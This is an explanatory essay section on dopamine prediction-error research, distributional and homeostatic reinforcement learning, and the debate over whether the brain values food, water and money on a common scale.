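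*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) showed this pattern in recordings from monkeys. The monkeys got juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice would have come. Nothing happened at that moment, so the drop must reflect an expectation of when the juice would come. Xu and colleagues named their language-model neurons after these cells.

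The prediction error differs from the reward. In the middle row of the table, the monkey gets all its juice, but the error at that moment is zero. In the theory, the error mainly corrects predictions and adjusts the policy, although Schultz and colleagues also thought that dopamine might influence actions directly.

Several details suggested that dopamine neurons broadcast one number. Their bursts did not distinguish apple from juice. Between 55% and 80% of them responded, mostly in the same way, and their signals reach large parts of the brain. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* linked the signal to choices. The researchers first worked out a utility function for juice from monkeys' choices, then recorded 83 neurons while monkeys received the outcomes of three gambles: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml. The responses to wins reflected how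 much utility the extra juice added, rather than its volume. Neurons that tracked volume would have responded equally to all three wins, because each was 0.15 ml above its gamble's average.

### Dopamine neurons that disagree

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, found that the same reward can raise the firing of some dopamine neurons and lower that of others. If every neuron carried the same prediction error, they would all fire more when a reward was better than expected and less when it was worse. Mice received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When the amount was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their normal rate and 10 fired significantly below it. In the mouse that supplied the most cells, 6 of 16 were above and 5 were below. The differences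 were also stable, since the amount at which a neuron switched from below its normal rate to above it in one half of the data predicted where it switched in the other half.

Their explanation is that neurons differ in how much they learn from good surprises (positive errors) relative to bad ones (negative errors). Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. A neuron that learns equally from both kinds of error settles on a prediction of 5. One that learns three times as much from positive errors as from negative ones settles on 7.5, where a positive error of 2.5 with triple weight balances a negative error of 7.5. One with the opposite bias settles on 2.5. If the animal then gets a reward of 5, the error is −2.5 for the neuron that predicts 7.5, 0 for the one that predicts 5 and +2.5 for the one that predicts 2.5.

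A second task used smells that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Ten of 31 neurons had significantly optimistic responses to the 50% smell and nine had pessimistic ones, while chance would produce about three in total. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity in primate cortex, though it doesn't explain all the differences between neurons there.

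A set of predictions like this can distinguish a certain reward of 5 from an even chance of 0 or 10, which a single expected reward cannot. But all the predictions are about amounts of the same reward. Dabney and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against the brain representing reward only as a single expected value, but they don't show whether it values food, water and safety on one scale.

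Other recordings show neurons that differ in what they respond to. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, Ben Engelhard recorded dopamine neurons in mice during a complex decision task. While the mice were navigating and deciding, different neurons responded to different features of the task. Once the reward came, the neurons behaved much more alike.

The feature-specific account, described in *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories*, explains this by proposing that each neuron receives only part of the information. Suppose a mouse's expected reward is the sum of one contribution from what it sees and one from where it is. When a promising object comes into view and raises the visual contribution by 0.3, a neuron with visual inputs registers an error of 0.3 and a neuron with position inputs registers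 none. When the reward arrives, both neurons receive the reward signal. The paper found a visual dopamine signal in mice that fits this account, but noted that the signal could also come from a different visual pathway.

This resembles reward decomposition, but Juozapaitis and colleagues' agents had one Q-value for each type of reward, while these neurons would share one reward and divide up the evidence that predicts it. Someone reading their activity could learn that the mouse expects a reward because of what it sees, but not whether it expects food or safety.

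In *Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) say the original theory is probably too simple. They name three problems: dopamine rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward, responds to sights and movements, and affects which action the animal takes. They argue that a more general notion of prediction error can explain these findings. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) considers a more radical idea, that the errors also help animals learn associations beyond value. For example, an animal might learn that a tone comes before grape juice and not before apple juice. A signal about value alone couldn't teach this if the animal likes both juices equally.

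### One scale for money, food and faces

Dopamine research is mostly about learning. Researchers have separately studied whether the brain compares options on a single scale, called a common currency, at the time of choice. Most of the human evidence comes from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a proxy for the activity of large groups of neurons.

Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, pooled such studies and concluded that the main area with a common scale is part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain. The review *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* lists studies in which activity in this area and its neighbours rose with amounts of money, the pleasantness of smells and tastes, the attractiveness of faces and the beauty of natural scenes. When people had to trade money for a look at attractive faces, activity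 in one part of the area also tracked their exchange rate between the two.

The exchange rates are the most persuasive evidence for a common currency. Two goods could activate the same area for unrelated reasons, but it would be a strange coincidence if the relative strength of their signals also matched the price a person was willing to pay. Even so, *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that overlapping signals don't prove a common currency, and that salience could produce many of the same results. Many of the earlier studies used only rewards, and a large prize is both more valuable and more attention-grabbing than a small one. Punishments can separate value from salience, because a large loss has a low value but still grabs attention.

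Recordings from single neurons are more precise. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises a series of experiments in which monkeys chose between juices while researchers recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Some neurons tracked the value of one juice on offer, some tracked which juice the monkey chose, and some tracked the value of the chosen juice, whichever it was. We would expect to find the last group if the brain values different juices on a common scale.

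### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not use a common scale of value by default. They define value strictly, as a number that an apple or a car has regardless of what else is on offer and that allows comparison with anything else. They accept that people can work out values when they have to.

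One of their objections is that the neurons' responses often depend on the alternatives. In an early study of orbitofrontal neurons, the response to option B was weak when the alternative was the better option A and strong when it was the worse option C. Neurons with a limited range of firing rates might produce this pattern by adjusting to the available options. But neurons that reflect the result of a comparison would produce the same pattern, and in that case their responses can't have been the input to the comparison.

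Hayden and Niv also object that the neurons may encode the identity of a reward instead of its value. Some orbitofrontal neurons fire more for better options, others fire less, and most show no relationship with value. If an experiment has only a few options and each neuron responds more strongly to an arbitrary subset of them, a few neurons will correlate with value by chance. To test this, they propose showing two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together for the first time. Neurons that represent value should respond as they do to one offer of 0.2 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had done this experiment.

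Signals can correlate with value even in a system that never calculates it. When a bee swarm needs a new home, each scout checks three or four of about 20 relevant features, estimates them badly and advertises the site if it seems good enough. Scouts for different sites then compete for followers until one site wins. A researcher who recorded the scouts' signals would find that they correlate with site quality, although no bee calculated any site's overall value.

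Their alternative is that animals learn policies directly, much as PPO does, and choose by a learned tendency to take each action. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After learning, the tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. Nobody could tell from these that the second action brings twice as much juice as the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third.

An experiment with human volunteers gives this some support. The volunteers learned which of two sometimes-rewarding options was better and which of two sometimes-punishing options was better. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to pick the punishing one, which had been the right choice in its own pair. They wouldn't do this if they were comparing fixed values, but they would if they had stored each option's value relative to the average of its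 pair. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a universal scale than against the use of values in general.

Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, replies that policy learning still requires a common currency. To adjust a policy, the agent has to add up the rewards that followed its actions, even ones as different as food and safety, and compare the totals. It therefore uses a common scale when it learns, even if it doesn't consult that scale when it acts. Sripada makes a similar argument about rules of thumb, such as comparing flats on price alone. People may not calculate a flat's overall value, but there is evidence that they learn from experience how much reward each rule brings and choose between rules on that basis.

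This is a fair point about learning, but an animal that used the scale only while learning would be like the robot trained with REINFORCE. "It valued the orange more" would describe how the animal acquired its habits, not what happened in its brain when it reached for the orange.

### Hunger, thirst and the worth of a drink

Any single scale of value has to account for need, because water is worth a lot to a thirsty animal and very little to one that has just drunk. Neural responses also change with need. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, orbitofrontal responses to a smell that signals a particular juice weaken after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

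Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, deal with this by making reward depend on the state of the body. Each need, such as water or blood sugar, has a set point. The animal's drive $D$ is its overall distance from all the set points, and its reward is the amount by which a step reduces that distance:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

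where $H_t$ is the list of the body's levels at step $t$. With food and water as the only needs, one version of the drive is $D=\sqrt{f^4+w^4}$, where $f$ and $w$ are the shortages of food and water. The table shows what one unit of each is then worth.

| Shortage of food, water | Reward for a unit of water | Reward for a unit of food |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 4.93 | 0.06 |
| 1, 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3, 1 | 0.06 | 4.93 |
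| 0, 0 | −1 | −1 |

The value of the same drink can be 4.93, close to zero or negative. Thirst also lowers the value of food. The animal is equally short of food in the first two rows, but a unit of food is worth 0.06 when the animal is very thirsty and 0.41 when it isn't.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking this reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. One can see why by adding up the discounted rewards, writing $D_t$ for the drive at step $t$:

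$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,(D_t-D_{t+1}) = D_0-(1-\gamma)\left(D_1+\gamma D_2+\gamma^2 D_3+\cdots\right)$$

The animal can't change its present drive $D_0$, so it gets the highest return by keeping its future drive as low as possible, especially in the near future. An animal with many needs can therefore still maximise a scalar reward, as the reward-is-enough hypothesis requires. As in the lamp task, the solution is to add the missing information to the state.

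*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the model, with some success, to measured dopamine responses that depend on whether an animal lacks salt. But a reward of 0.41 could come from food or from water, and finding out which requires looking at the body's levels, which the model keeps separate until the last step.

### One learner or four

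An agent could also keep its needs separate until it chooses an action. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs in a simulation. An agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated near a different point. It had an internal level for each resource, which fell slowly unless the agent was near that resource. One version had a single Q-network that learned from the combined drive. The other had a separate Q-network for each need, with about the same number of parameters in total, and chose the action with the highest summed Q-value.

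The single learner did better the longer it explored at random early on. The four-part agent matched or beat the best single learners with almost no random exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when the need for water directs the agent's moves, the food network gets data from a part of the grid that its own choices would not have reached.

Halfway through another test, the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, above its set point of 5. The four-part agent kept its other three levels steady, while the single learner's were disrupted and didn't clearly recover. The formula for the combined drive may be part of the reason. A level stuck 15 above its set point contributes 15⁴ under the square root. Bringing another level from 4 up to 5 then earns a reward of only about 0.002, compared with 1 when every other level is at its set point. The single learner had almost no reward left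 to learn from, and a different formula might have protected it without separate networks.

The longer journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long described humans as made up of "multiple selves". The simulations show that separate learners can be useful, which is a reason to look for them in the brain, but they don't show that the brain has them. The four-part agent in the 2022 experiment learns from several rewards but adds its Q-values into one number before it acts. Evidence that the brain uses a common scale when it chooses therefore wouldn't rule out separate rewards during learning.

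### From a recording to the cause of a choice

A recording shows which brain activity accompanied a choice, and its timing can rule out some causes. The burst that follows unexpected juice comes after the monkey has touched the lever, so it can't have caused that movement, though it may make the next one more likely. Signals that come before the choice are better candidates. In the monkeys choosing between juices, chance variations in orbitofrontal activity from one trial to the next correlated with variations in their choices, but changes in attention could have produced both.

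Changing the activity is a stronger test, but the results conflict. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites experiments in which electrical stimulation linked orbitofrontal signals about offers causally to choices. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports its result in its title. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that damaging or switching off the orbitofrontal cortex has produced conflicting results across studies, and that interfering with several other regions also changes decisions. Stimulation can change a choice through a pathway that the animal doesn't normally need, and an animal can sometimes manage without a region it normally uses, so neither kind of result alone establishes whether choices normally depend on the orbitofrontal cortex.

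Even a clean result would show only a change in how often a monkey chooses each juice. If stimulation raised its choices of grape juice from 60 in 100 to 70 in 100, it would have caused about ten extra choices of grape, but we couldn't identify which ten. Experimenters can't rerun a trial from the same starting point with one thing changed, as *D'BEAST* does with a simulated car, because the monkey is a little less thirsty and a little more experienced on every trial.

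It is easier to test whether a need affects an animal's choices than whether a value does. Researchers can let an animal that has been choosing water drink its fill. If it then switches to food, thirst was part of the reason it had been choosing water. But the animal would switch in the same way whether it compared both options on one scale, had separate learners for food and water that competed for control, or followed a fixed rule to drink whenever it was thirsty.
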